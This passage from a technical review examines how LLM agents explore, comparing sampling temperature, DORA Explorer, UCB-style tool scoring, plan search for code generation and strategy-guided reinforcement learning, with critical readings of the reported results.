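The increase comes late. $\lambda$ is only about 3 halfway through the run and about 11 at the three-quarter mark. They ran Llama-3.1 8B on the five-button version for 500 rounds, with 20 runs for each method that uses the model and 1,000 for each classical algorithm:

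| Method | Regret | Runs with a suffix failure | Presses on the best button |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% | 10.0% |
| Temperature 1 | 86.9 | 85% | 13.1% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% | 67.5% |
| Temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 37.2 | 0% | 69.8% |
| DORA Explorer | 28.7 | 0% | 70.3% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% | 74.3% |
| UCB | 17.6 | 1.1% | 82.4% |

At temperatures of 0 and 1, the agent did worse than one that pressed buttons at random. The results at temperature 0 are what one would expect if the agent pressed the same button throughout each run and that button was the best one in two runs out of 20.

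At temperature 1.5, regret is only six points higher than DORA Explorer's. Gurjar and colleagues say that temperatures above 1 produce more invalid actions (answers that break the required format or name no real button), but they do not give a count. An invalid answer earns nothing and adds 0.2 to the regret, the same as a wrong press. The published averages are consistent with about 16 invalid answers in 500 at temperature 1.5, if the last column counts only valid answers. That would explain about two of the six points. The other four are weak evidence of an advantage for DORA Explorer, because there were only 20 runs and the table has no error bars.

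The advantage was clearer over 200 rounds, where random pressing would give a regret of 32. Regret was 28.5 at temperature 1.5 and 15.3 with DORA Explorer, which suggests that DORA Explorer finds the best button sooner and that the high temperature partly catches up later. Runs of different lengths are only loosely comparable, though, because the prompt tells the model how many rounds there are. Gurjar and colleagues also tuned $\alpha$ on this bandit with this model, which favours their method a little.

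UCB had the lowest regret in the table without making any random draws. In a problem this simple, a good record of what the agent has tried helps more than well-designed random selection.

### Text adventures

A bandit agent has five valid answers, so a high temperature can do only limited harm. In a text adventure, the agent must write a command that the game can parse, and most strings of words are useless. Gurjar and colleagues used TALES, a suite of five such environments with tasks that range from following recipes to long puzzle games, and scored agents by the percentage of available points they earned. In the cooking game TextWorld, Llama-3.1 8B scored 39.4% at temperature 0, 14.3% at temperature 1 and 0% at 1.5. The temperature that almost matched DORA Explorer on the bandit was useless here because most of the extra variety was invalid or incoherent commands.

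In the best-known result, Qwen-2.5 7B's score in TextWorld rose from 31.4% with ReAct, a standard prompt that asks for a short thought before each action, to 45.4% with DORA Explorer (45.5% in the abstract). Across four models and five environments, DORA Explorer had the highest score in 13 of the 20 combinations, tied for the highest in two, and lost in five. Four of the losses came in Jericho, a collection of long games written for people, where no model reached 6% with any method. Two of the wins and one of the ties are weak evidence because each depends on a single success in 36 attempts. They came in the household environment AlfWorld, where Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral Small and Qwen each scored 2.8% with DORA Explorer. Llama and Mistral scored zero there with every other prompt, and Qwen scored the same with ReAct.

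DORA Explorer also got stuck less often. With Llama-3.1 8B in TextWorld, the agent repeated an action at the same observation 185 times, compared with more than 600 times under every other prompt. It reached a new state within three steps after 19.5% of these repeats, compared with at most 3.6% under the other prompts. Part of this follows from the design, because the code removes used actions from the list whenever the agent explores. DORA Explorer used about twice as many tokens as a prompt that encourages exploration, but fewer than ReAct.

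The most useful ablation removed only the probabilities. The model still decided when to explore and wrote the same kind of list, and the code still removed used actions, but it then drew uniformly from the rest. Qwen's TextWorld score fell to 15.3%, about half the 29.2% it achieved with a plain prompt and no exploration. So moving the draw from tokens to actions is not enough, and may do harm, if the probabilities ignore how good the actions are likely to be. In a single test run, Mistral Small's score also fell, from 69.6% to 9.2%, when exploration followed the fixed schedule from the bandit test instead of the model deciding when to explore.

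Gurjar and colleagues do not report results for a version that always takes the highest-scoring unused action, so readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from the random draw and how much comes from not repeating actions that have already failed to change anything. An agent can follow that second rule without any randomness.

### A drawn hypothesis and a rule without a draw

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, built an agent that draws a hypothesis about its environment and acts on it. The algorithm, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, extends Thompson sampling to tasks with several steps. A language model performs each of its three parts. One call draws one plausible hypothesis from a plain-language description of the agent's current knowledge and uncertainty. Further calls choose the actions that would be best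 if that hypothesis were true. When the episode ends, another call updates the description.

In the word game Wordle, for example, the hypothesis is a five-letter word that fits the clues so far, and the agent enters it letter by letter, so one draw covers five actions. This is the same idea as keeping one head of a bootstrapped DQN for a whole episode, but a reviewer can read the draw and check whether the agent's guess followed from it. With GPT-4o, the method explored Wordle words and the codes of a three-digit lock more effectively than three earlier designs for language-model agents. In a customer-service task, it did far better than the other agents when Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the initial list of possible faults contained the true one, but not when the model wrote the list unaided and could leave it out.

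In Arumugam and Griffiths's bandit test, the "plausible hypothesis" the model drew at a sampling temperature of 1 often favoured the button with the most successes so far, so the agent behaved almost greedily. At 1.2 it explored more like Thompson sampling and even had lower regret over 100 rounds, though they ran only 20 trials. They could have avoided tuning the temperature here by using a line of code to draw from the exact Beta distributions, since the written knowledge already contained success and failure counts for each button.

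OLIVIA makes no draw among actions. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, take the vector of numbers $u$ that the model computes just before it names a tool, which summarises the task and the history, and use it to score each tool $a$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \hat\theta_a^{\top} u + \alpha\sqrt{u^{\top} A_a^{-1} u}.$$

The first term predicts the tool's reward in this situation. The second is a UCB bonus, in which the matrix $A_a$ records the situations where the agent has used the tool before. If exactly the same situation recurs and $u$ has length 1, the bonus after $n$ uses is $\alpha/\sqrt{1+n}$, which falls to half its initial value after three uses and a tenth after 99. The agent uses the tool with the highest score, and the code updates that tool's records after each reward without changing the language model.

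On four tool-use benchmarks, OLIVIA chose the right tools more often than ReAct with both small models tested. On the function-calling benchmark BFCL, Qwen3-4B's F1 score rose from 0.272 to 0.366. F1 combines the share of chosen tools that were right with the share of right tools that were chosen. But after every step in these tests, OLIVIA received a reward based on whether the chosen tool was in the reference solution, and a deployed agent seldom gets feedback that quickly. In a simulated test, F1 was 0.323 when feedback came only at the end of each task, compared with 0.536 when it came after every step.

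Yu and colleagues preferred UCB to Thompson sampling partly because random draws can make a deployed agent harder to diagnose. Given the same vector and past feedback, OLIVIA always picks the same tool, and the two terms of the score show whether it picked that tool because it looked good or because it had rarely been tried. But any change in the model's written reasoning changes the vector, so the choice of tool is repeatable only if the text before it is the same.

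### Asking a model to toss the coin

Arumugam and Griffiths had the model make the random draw, while DORA Explorer uses code. This matters when a designer wants specific odds, such as 70% for one supplier and 30% for another. If the model gave the first supplier's token a probability of exactly 0.7, ordinary sampling at temperature 1 would produce the right proportions. But putting "0.7" in the prompt doesn't make the model assign that probability to the token.

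Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 random draws from each of 15 distributions, without access to tools. When each draw was a separate request, as it would be for an agent at a decision point, ten models failed the statistical test on all 15 distributions and the other passed on one. Tests with 1,000 draws can detect small deviations, so the size of the errors is more informative than the number of failures. When models were supposed to return 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, the median model's share of ones was off by about 31 percentage points, which is about the error that always answering 1 would give. A random-number generator in the scaffold would typically be off by 1.4 points over 1,000 draws.

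The models did better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, with a median error of about 6 points, presumably because they could see the earlier numbers and compensate. An agent that makes one choice per run has no such list. The bias also persisted when the draw was part of a larger task. When GPT-4o was asked to write medical quiz questions with the correct answer placed at random among four positions, it put the answer second in 46.8% of cases and last in 5.5%.

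The bias is worst where the odds are uneven. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, asked five models to choose heads with probability 0.3 and tails with probability 0.7, in ten sets of 100 separate requests. They measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.11728 in every set, which is exactly the score for answering "tails" every time.

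### Random strings and stated odds

As a remedy, Misaki and Akiba propose having the model write a random string first and then compute its choice from that string. Models often do this by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after a division. For example, the codes for "k7Q" are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243, and dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If remainders 0 to 2 mean heads and 3 to 9 mean tails, the answer is tails.

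The string need not be perfectly random, because adding characters together cancels much of their bias. If each character independently has a 60% chance of having an odd code, the sum of five codes is odd with a probability of 50.016%. Real strings from a model are not independent in this way, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for correlated characters if the model combines them with a suitable randomly chosen hash function. The table gives their measured divergences, multiplied by 1,000, for the uneven coin and for nine options of which one should have a probability of 0.36 and the others 0.08 each:

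| Source of the draw | Coin, plain request | Coin, with string | Nine options, plain request | Nine options, with string |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
| o4-mini-high | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |

Python's random-number generator scored 1.9 on the coin and 13.7 on the nine options, since even a perfect sampler is slightly off in 100 draws. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which reason at length before answering, were about as accurate as the generator. The other models improved greatly but were still noticeably less accurate. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often got the arithmetic wrong, and QwQ-32B sometimes used only the first character of its string, which brought the bias back.

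The string method makes sense when a user can change only the prompt. If the scaffold's code can make the draw, the string method uses extra tokens and is harder to audit. An auditor can repeat the arithmetic on a visible string but cannot establish how likely the model was to write that string. If the model's reasoning is hidden, the string may be missing from the log. Alternatively, the scaffold can supply a fresh random string for the model to convert into a choice. This also helped DeepSeek-R1, though less than its own strings did when the odds were uneven.

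*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem that a model asked repeatedly for one joke or one idea keeps returning the same few. The paper attributes this partly to the human ratings used in training, because people tend to prefer familiar text, even between equally correct answers. Its analysis shows that, among equally good answers, this preference raises each of the original model's probabilities to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1 and then rescales them to add up to one. With $\gamma = 3$, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effect is like that of a lower temperature built into the model.

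The *Verbalized Sampling* prompt asks for several answers, such as five, with the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. However, asking for the probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling performed about the same as a plain request for all the answers. With GPT-4o and a limit of 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions, and the request with probabilities covered 87.2%. A different wording of the prompt put the version with probabilities slightly ahead. DORA Explorer also asks for a list without probabilities, and takes its odds from log-probabilities.

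An agent's code can also draw actions from the probabilities a model states. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried this in 2024, with GPT-4 giving odds for the five buttons and a program making the draw. The suffix failures disappeared and the program drew correctly, but GPT-4's odds were too even. Over 100 rounds, the least-pressed button still received 8 to 10% of the presses, compared with about 6% under Thompson sampling, and in longer runs GPT-4 never narrowed its choices down. If the scaffold logs the odds in each round, a reviewer can easily find this fault by seeing that they hardly changed as the evidence came in.

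## Drawing among plans in code generation

A program can fail because of a slip in the code or because the plan behind it was wrong. If a contest problem has a million items and the plan is to compare every pair, the program will run out of time however carefully the model writes it. Programming contests are useful for studying these failures because hidden tests check each program automatically. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) used contest problems for an early comparison between varying the plan and varying the tokens in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*.

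### Three ways to make many attempts

Repeated sampling gives the model the same problem each time and draws every program token by token. Wang and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 0.9, after trying values from 0 to 1.2. They observed that even at high temperatures, the samples often changed minor details of the code but kept the same faulty idea.

IdeaSearch calls the model twice per attempt. In the first call, the model describes a solution in words, which Wang and colleagues call a sketch, following instructions to go beyond the first idea that seems right. In the second, it receives the problem and the sketch and writes the program.

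PlanSearch builds its plans from observations about the problem. The model first lists a few, usually three to six. Code then forms every set of at most two observations, including the empty set, so $n$ observations give $1 + n + \binom{n}{2}$ sets. The model derives second-order observations from each set, and code again forms every set of at most two. The model writes a plan from each resulting combination. It is then prompted to suppose that the plan is wrong and criticise it, and it writes a second plan. Finally, it turns each plan into pseudocode and the pseudocode into Python. With four observations at each stage, there are 11 × 11 = 121 combinations and 242 programs. In practice, PlanSearch usually wrote 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many of the observations may be false, but they are meant to push the model towards ideas it would not otherwise have tried.

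PlanSearch uses code to work through every combination of observations, rather than drawing among plans at random. Chance enters only through the tokens the model samples when it writes the observations, plans and programs. A designer limited to one attempt would have to draw one combination. The log of that draw would be easy to read, since it would contain just the available observations and the ones chosen.

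### How much the plan decides

Wang and colleagues first checked whether a good plan is enough for a model to solve a problem. They took programs that had passed the tests, had a model describe each one in words, and gave the problem and the description to GPT-4o-mini. Its success rate rose considerably, even when the description was only about ten tokens long.

They then had GPT-4o-mini write five sketches of its own for each problem and 25 programs from each sketch. After excluding problems that the model always or never solved, they had 75 problems, 375 sketches and 9,375 programs. Once the sketch was fixed, the solve rates moved towards 0% or 100%, meaning that most sketches either nearly always led to a working program or hardly ever did.

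The law of total variance gives a way to measure this. Let $Y$ be 1 if a program passes and 0 if it fails, and let $p_S$ be the chance of passing with plan $S$. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(p_S)}_{\text{between plans}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p_S(1 - p_S)]}_{\text{within plans}}.$$

Suppose two plans are equally likely, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. The overall success rate is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each plan's rate differs from the average by 0.4, so the variance between plans is 0.4² = 0.16, and the remaining 0.09 is variance within plans. The choice of plan therefore accounts for 64% of the total. If the plans succeeded 60% and 40% of the time, it would account for only 4%.

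Some of the polarisation would appear in any experiment of this kind. By the same law, the solve rates of separate sketches must vary at least as much as the solve rates of whole problems. Small batches add to it, since a sketch with a true success rate of 5% will produce no working program in 28% of batches of 25. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the variance depends on whether the idea is correct, but they support this with a histogram and do not calculate how much of the variance the idea accounts for.

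The balance also depends on how well the model can carry out a plan. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) describes a test on mathematics problems with a diffusion model, a language model that fills in a whole answer over several passes. In 59% of the failures, the plan was correct but the model made a mistake in carrying it out, mostly in arithmetic. The plan misled the model in only 16% of failures. For a model like that, a second try at the same plan may help more than a new plan.

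### New plans or new wordings

With the 90% and 10% plans, a designer who draws one plan and writes two programs from it gets at least one success with probability 0.59. Drawing a new plan for the second program raises this to 0.75. The difference of 0.16 is exactly the variance between plans, and for two attempts this is always so. In general, with $m$ independently drawn plans and $r$ programs from each,

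$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - \left(\mathbb{E}[(1 - p_S)^r]\right)^m.$$

The probability that at least one program succeeds is 0.999 with one program from each of ten plans, 0.988 with two programs from each of five plans, and 0.826 with ten programs from one plan.

This assumes that generating a plan takes no compute. Suppose instead that it takes as much as generating five programs. Enough compute for 12 programs then allows two plans with one program each, which succeed with probability 0.75, or one plan with seven programs, which succeeds with probability 0.76. The options are nearly equal because even a program written from the bad plan works one time in ten. If such programs never worked, seven programs from a single plan would succeed with probability at most 0.5, and two plans with one program each would succeed with probability 0.70.

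Repeated sampling, however, can also try different plans, because each attempt starts afresh, though the model may never write its plan down. When attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ is $1 - (1 - \bar p)^k$, which depends only on the average success rate $\bar p$ and not on how success rates vary among plans. Writing the plan separately therefore helps only if it makes good plans more common or stops the attempts from repeating one another. Suppose the model's usual plan never works, and another plan that works nine times in ten comes up in 1% of attempts. Ten ordinary attempts then succeed with probability 0.086. If a search over plans raises the better plan's share to 20%, that probability rises to 0.86. When the usual plan is the good one, spreading attempts across other plans lowers the success rate.

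### Results on LiveCodeBench

Wang and colleagues tested the three methods on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and used only problems published between May and September 2024 so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have seen them in training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one plain attempt and each method's pass@200 (at least one success in 200 attempts):

| Model | One plain attempt | Repeated sampling, 200 | IdeaSearch, 200 | PlanSearch, 200 |
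|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

With Claude, PlanSearch reached 77.0%, compared with 55.6% for repeated sampling and 40.3% for one attempt, a gain of 21.4 points over repeated sampling. The paper's abstract instead compares the 77.0% with 60.6% for repeated sampling and 41.4% for one attempt, which are the best results among the first four models and came from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. IdeaSearch alone added 14.6 of the 21.4 points, so most of the gain came from writing an idea before the code, and the rest came from the elaborate combination of observations. Part of the gain may also come from the extra reasoning rather than from variety, although IdeaSearch did somewhat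 better than an ordinary prompt to reason step by step.

A single PlanSearch attempt is often worse than a plain one. Wang and colleagues report this for several models, most notably Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench, and PlanSearch had no significant lead until about the fourth attempt. They use two imaginary models and three problems to illustrate how doing worse on one attempt can go with doing better over many. One model solves the problems with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, the other with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt at each problem, the first model solves 53% of them on average and the second 13%. With 20 attempts, the first model reaches only 67%, because it still almost never solves the first problem, and the second reaches 84%.

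Comparing the methods at equal numbers of attempts also favors PlanSearch, because it used about 1,428 tokens for each program, compared with 244 for repeated sampling. The tokens needed for 200 PlanSearch attempts would be enough for about 1,170 plain ones. When Wang and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens, PlanSearch did better only with about 10,000 tokens or more per problem.

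The gain almost vanished with o1-mini, the only model tested that already reasoned at length before answering. Wang and colleagues suggest that adding one search to another brings diminishing returns, and that there is little room to improve on a benchmark where the model already solves over 90% of the problems. Since reasoning models are now standard, the 21-point gain is best read as a result about 2024 models.

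### Finding the program that works

The 77.0% depends on using the hidden tests to find the working program among the 200. A user who lacked those tests and picked a program at random would have only the success rate of a single attempt, which PlanSearch tends to lower.

Contest problems come with a few public tests, which can greatly reduce the number of submissions needed. When Wang and colleagues discarded every program that failed these tests, PlanSearch with Claude reached 77.1% with 20 submissions per problem instead of 200. The model still has to write the full pool of programs first, and a problem counts as solved only if one of the 20 passes the hidden tests.

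Weak tests limit the gain however many programs the model writes. Suppose 2% of programs for a problem are correct, and 5% of the wrong ones also pass the available tests. Then only 29% of the passing programs are correct, and writing more programs doesn't change that proportion. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) derives this kind of limit for any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Real unit tests sometimes accept wrong programs, and as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out, they may also reject correct ones.

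Searching over plans could in principle raise or lower the ceiling, because it may produce more correct programs but also produces new kinds of wrong ones, which the tests may be worse at catching. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends remeasuring a checker's error rates whenever the generator changes. Switching from repeated sampling to PlanSearch changes the generator, so that recommendation applies here.

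### Who decides that two ideas differ

To show that variety explains the gains, Wang and colleagues gave each method a diversity score. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of programs, with a description of each in words, and answered yes or no to whether they shared the same idea. If $S(c_i, c_j)$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the score for $n$ programs is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} S(c_i, c_j)}{\binom{n}{2}},$$

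the share of pairs with different ideas. Among 40 programs, two equally common ideas give a score of 0.51, and a single exception among 39 alike gives 0.05. Across models and methods, higher scores went with larger improvements from one attempt to 200.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The improvement is measured relative to the method's own success rate on one attempt, so a method that starts lower shows a larger improvement even if it ends at the same rate. Rising from 35% to 77% is an improvement of 120%, while rising from 40% to 77% is about 93%. The diversity score also counts variety among wrong programs.

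The judge's reliability is also uncertain. Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, had three models judge which texts in the same 400 sets were similar, and calculated each set's diversity from the answers. The results from different judges agreed only partly, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.66. In a study of contest programs, *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) found that model judges disagreed mainly about how different two programs must be to count as different algorithms. The yes-or-no question put to GPT-4o-mini depends on that threshold. This doesn't affect the LiveCodeBench scores, which come from running the programs, but it makes the explanation for them less certain.

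### Varied ideas in AI research agents

For agents that work over many steps, the best evidence comes from machine-learning tasks. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions in which agents train models and earn medals by comparison with human entrants. Each agent begins with up to five ideas, and the study measured their variety as the entropy of the types of model they proposed to train. Agents with more varied ideas won more medals. However, the runs formed two clusters, with the stronger language models high on both variety and medals, so the correlation could just mean that better models also propose more varied ideas.

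A controlled experiment with DeepSeek-R1 tested the effect of making an agent's ideas less varied. The normal scaffold shows the agent its earlier ideas, asks for a different approach each time and varies how complex the next idea should be. The altered prompt asked for similar ideas instead. With it, the agent considered at most two types of model on 70% of tasks, up from 40%. On 22 tasks with ten runs each, the share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one scaffold and 8.4 with another.

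About half of that decline came from two competitions on text normalisation, where the agents with similar ideas repeatedly tried to use the same model, T5, and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other approaches. Variety here protected the agent against plans it could not carry out, a benefit that may shrink as agents become better programmers. The experiment only reduced variety below the normal level, so it doesn't show whether raising it above that level would win more medals.

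Audran-Reiss and colleagues also tried to vary the agent's ideas by changing the temperature. They removed the prompts that encourage different ideas and ran DeepSeek-R1 above and below its recommended setting of 0.6. The medal rate did not change, and of their five measures, only a ranking based on head-to-head comparisons improved at higher temperatures. They suspect that the temperature also affected how well the agent wrote its code, which would hide any benefit from better ideas. Because each run used a single temperature throughout, the experiment cannot separate the effect on ideas from the effect on code.

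Newer research systems do not automatically produce varied ideas either. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared systems that propose research ideas and found that the idea stages of end-to-end "AI scientists" gave the most feasible proposals. The proposals from The AI Scientist, running on GPT-5.4, were also the least original.

### A higher temperature for the plan alone

The method of Ahmed and colleagues does separate the two temperatures. Before every one to three lines of code, the model writes a comment that states what the lines are for, and it draws the comment at a higher temperature than the code. They justify this with an identity for entropy:

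$$H(\text{code}) = H(\text{intent}) + H(\text{code} \mid \text{intent}) - H(\text{intent} \mid \text{code}).$$

The last term is the variety in the comments that the code does not reflect. Sampling the code at a higher temperature raises the middle term, but it also raises the last term because the code follows its comments less closely.

On 182 LiveCodeBench problems from 2025, the open model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B solved 48 within ten attempts using ordinary sampling. It solved 52 when it wrote the comments at the same temperature as the code, and 55 when it wrote them at a higher temperature. About half of the gain therefore came from simply stating a plan. The three extra problems solved at the higher temperature could be due to chance, and on a mathematics benchmark the separate temperature made no difference.

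The drop in reliability was clearer. Success on a single attempt fell from 18.7% to 16.5%, and the number of problems on which all ten attempts succeeded fell from 18 to 5. An agent that must be right every time would do worse with the varied plans, even though they led to more solutions.

Jangra and Muresan asked 24 newer models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems and estimated the effective number of different algorithms among the correct solutions. The highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, compared with 14.27 for human programmers, even though the human pools were usually about half the size. With three open models, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 added about one algorithm, and raising it further to 1.2 added another half. Showing the model its earlier solutions and asking for a different one added between 1 and 6 algorithms, depending on the model.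 With that method, Gemma 4 31B reached 70.5% of human diversity in pools of equal size.

Variety was harder to get when the researchers chose the plan themselves. A model used the general approach it already favoured in 93.8% of cases when told to do so. When told to use the other of two approaches that people had used successfully, it did so in only 34.7% of cases, up from 15.4% without the instruction. Drawing a plan at random may therefore leave the program unchanged when the model doesn't favour that plan.

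## Agent training with a high temperature for strategies and a lower one for actions

Ahmed and colleagues generated comments at a higher temperature than code without changing the model. Using separate temperatures is also useful in training, because a model that happens on a good plan once can learn to choose it more often. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) at Apple trained agents with a higher temperature for plans, which they call strategies, than for actions. They compared these agents with others whose training encouraged variety in tokens or actions.

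### Learning from a group of attempts

The training algorithm was again GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, with groups of 16 attempts in the coding experiments. It scores attempt $i$ by comparing its reward $R_i$, here 1 for success and 0 for failure, with the rewards of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, it scores 3.87 and each failure scores −0.26. If none succeeds, every score is zero, so the group provides no training signal.

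On hard tasks, most groups of attempts contain no success. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a success. If better exploration raises the rate to one in 100, 15% do.

### Strategies at 1.2, code at 0.7

In the coding tasks, the prompt of Strategy-Guided Exploration asks for a strategy under one heading and the code under another. The sampling program draws the tokens of the strategy at a temperature of 1.2 and all later tokens at 0.7. For the three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 used as an example earlier, the top token has a probability of 0.62 at the higher temperature and 0.77 at the lower one, and the last token has 0.12 and 0.04. Szot and colleagues call this mixed-temperature sampling. If $o$ is what the agent observes, $s$ the strategy, $y$ any further reasoning and $a$ the action, the model's output has the probability

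$$S_\pi(s \mid o)\;\pi(y \mid s, o)\;\pi(a \mid y, s, o),$$

and only the first factor uses the high temperature. The draws are still token draws, but the extra randomness goes into the description of what to do.

The training program also stores strategies from earlier attempts, up to 32 that failed and 32 that succeeded. It puts a failed strategy for the same task into the prompt with a probability of 0.25. In most environments, it then has the model criticise that strategy and write a better one. In the coding tasks, the model also sees which tests failed or what error the code raised. If the program has not chosen a failed strategy, it adds a successful one as inspiration with a probability of 0.1 (0.5 in one environment). The stored strategies also add some variety because they come from older versions of the model. The model reflects on earlier strategies in this way only during training.

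### Results on unseen tasks

The experiments covered four environments, and the agent earned a reward only for complete success. In the coding environment, it gets a hard programming problem and two tries, with the errors from the first try as help for the second. In AndroidWorld, it sees a picture of a phone's screen and taps, swipes or types. In Language Rearrangement, it moves objects around a simulated home to follow an instruction, such as putting all the apples in the fridge. In AppWorld, it writes Python code that calls the functions of nine simulated apps. After training on one set of tasks, the agents attempted others they had not seen. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with standard errors over three training runs:

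| Environment | Model | Before training | GRPO | Strategy-Guided Exploration |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | Qwen3-4B | 13.5 | 22.0 ± 0.3 | 29.2 ± 0.7 |
| AndroidWorld | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16.7 | 21.9 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.3 |
| Household rearrangement | Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 46.0 ± 0.4 | 60.8 ± 0.6 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3-8B | 47.8 | 49.3 ± 5.0 | 66.6 ± 2.9 |

These gains are large and appear in very different kinds of task. The standard errors slightly understate the uncertainty, because they measure only the variation between training runs and not the variation due to the choice of test tasks. AndroidWorld had 30 test tasks, so its gain of 14.8 points over GRPO amounts to between four and five tasks. AppWorld had 57, so its gain amounts to about ten.

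On the training tasks, Szot and colleagues compared their method with three other exploration methods. The first gave a bonus for uncertain tokens, the second rewarded actions that a small neural network scored as new, and the third trained the model to write an abstract description of the problem before solving it. The last two were tested only on the coding tasks, where they did worse than plain GRPO.

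After training on the coding problems, the agent also solved more of them in a single attempt than the original model could in many. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) had raised the possibility that this kind of training only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve with enough attempts. The original Qwen3-4B solved 69% of the 606 training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts, by which point further attempts had stopped helping. With a single attempt, Strategy-Guided Exploration reached 73%, or about 24 more problems, while the best comparison method reached 64%. The agent also exceeded the original model's many-attempt result in the household environment, but in AndroidWorld and AppWorld it did so only when it, too, had many attempts.

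A problem that the original model failed 2,048 times was not necessarily impossible for it, since a model with a one-in-700 chance of success per attempt would still fail that many times in a row about 5% of the time. Training also gives the model about 1,700 attempts at each coding problem over 1,000 updates, and what it learns from easier problems can help with harder ones. But plain GRPO had these advantages too and stayed below the ceiling. The full method also used reflection, which showed the model its earlier failures, while the original model's 2,048 attempts were independent. The result is therefore good evidence that the whole method explores better, but weaker evidence that the temperature split is responsible.

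### What the temperature split contributes

All the comparison methods used the strategy prompt, so the gains in the table do not come from writing a plan first. Plain GRPO ended only slightly higher with the prompt than without it. In the PlanSearch experiments on contest problems, by contrast, writing an idea before the code accounted for most of the improvement.

To separate the effects of the remaining parts, Szot and colleagues took 144 coding problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all of 256 attempts and trained the larger Qwen3-8B on them. In two versions, they kept reflection but drew all tokens at one temperature, either the default or the high one. Both learned less well than the version with two temperatures, so the temperature split has an effect of its own in coding. The result for the uniformly high temperature is consistent with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize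 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which a base model's performance dropped above a temperature of 1.0 because its text became less coherent. Removing reflection also hurt, and the failed strategies mattered more than the successful ones. The other three environments had no such test, so we don't know how much of the 14.8 points on phone tasks came from the temperatures rather than from reflection.

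A second test used a grid of temperature pairs on a model without this training. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts was highest when the strategy had a high temperature and the rest had a lower one. However, the success rate on a single attempt fell, as it did with PlanSearch. That drop matters little in training, but it is a reason to lower the temperature afterwards.

In one phone task, the agent must create a text file in a note-taking app. It has typed the name and now has to change the file extension from .md to .txt, which it can do only through a dropdown menu. Szot and colleagues sampled 16 actions from this same screen. With ordinary sampling, the agent kept tapping the filename field at slightly different points, which count as different actions by their coordinates but all have the same effect. When strategies were sampled at a higher temperature than actions, the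 taps spread over several parts of the dialogue box and one of them opened the menu, though many of the others were wrong.

One correct tap can be enough for GRPO. As a hypothetical example, suppose ordinary sampling opens the menu in 0.5% of attempts and varied strategies do so in 10%. With the groups of six attempts used in AndroidWorld, the chance that at least one attempt opens the menu would rise from 3% to 47%. In the coding environment, Szot and colleagues measured this variety directly, counting two programs as different outcomes only if they failed different sets of tests. They found that their method produced more distinct outcomes during training than GRPO did.

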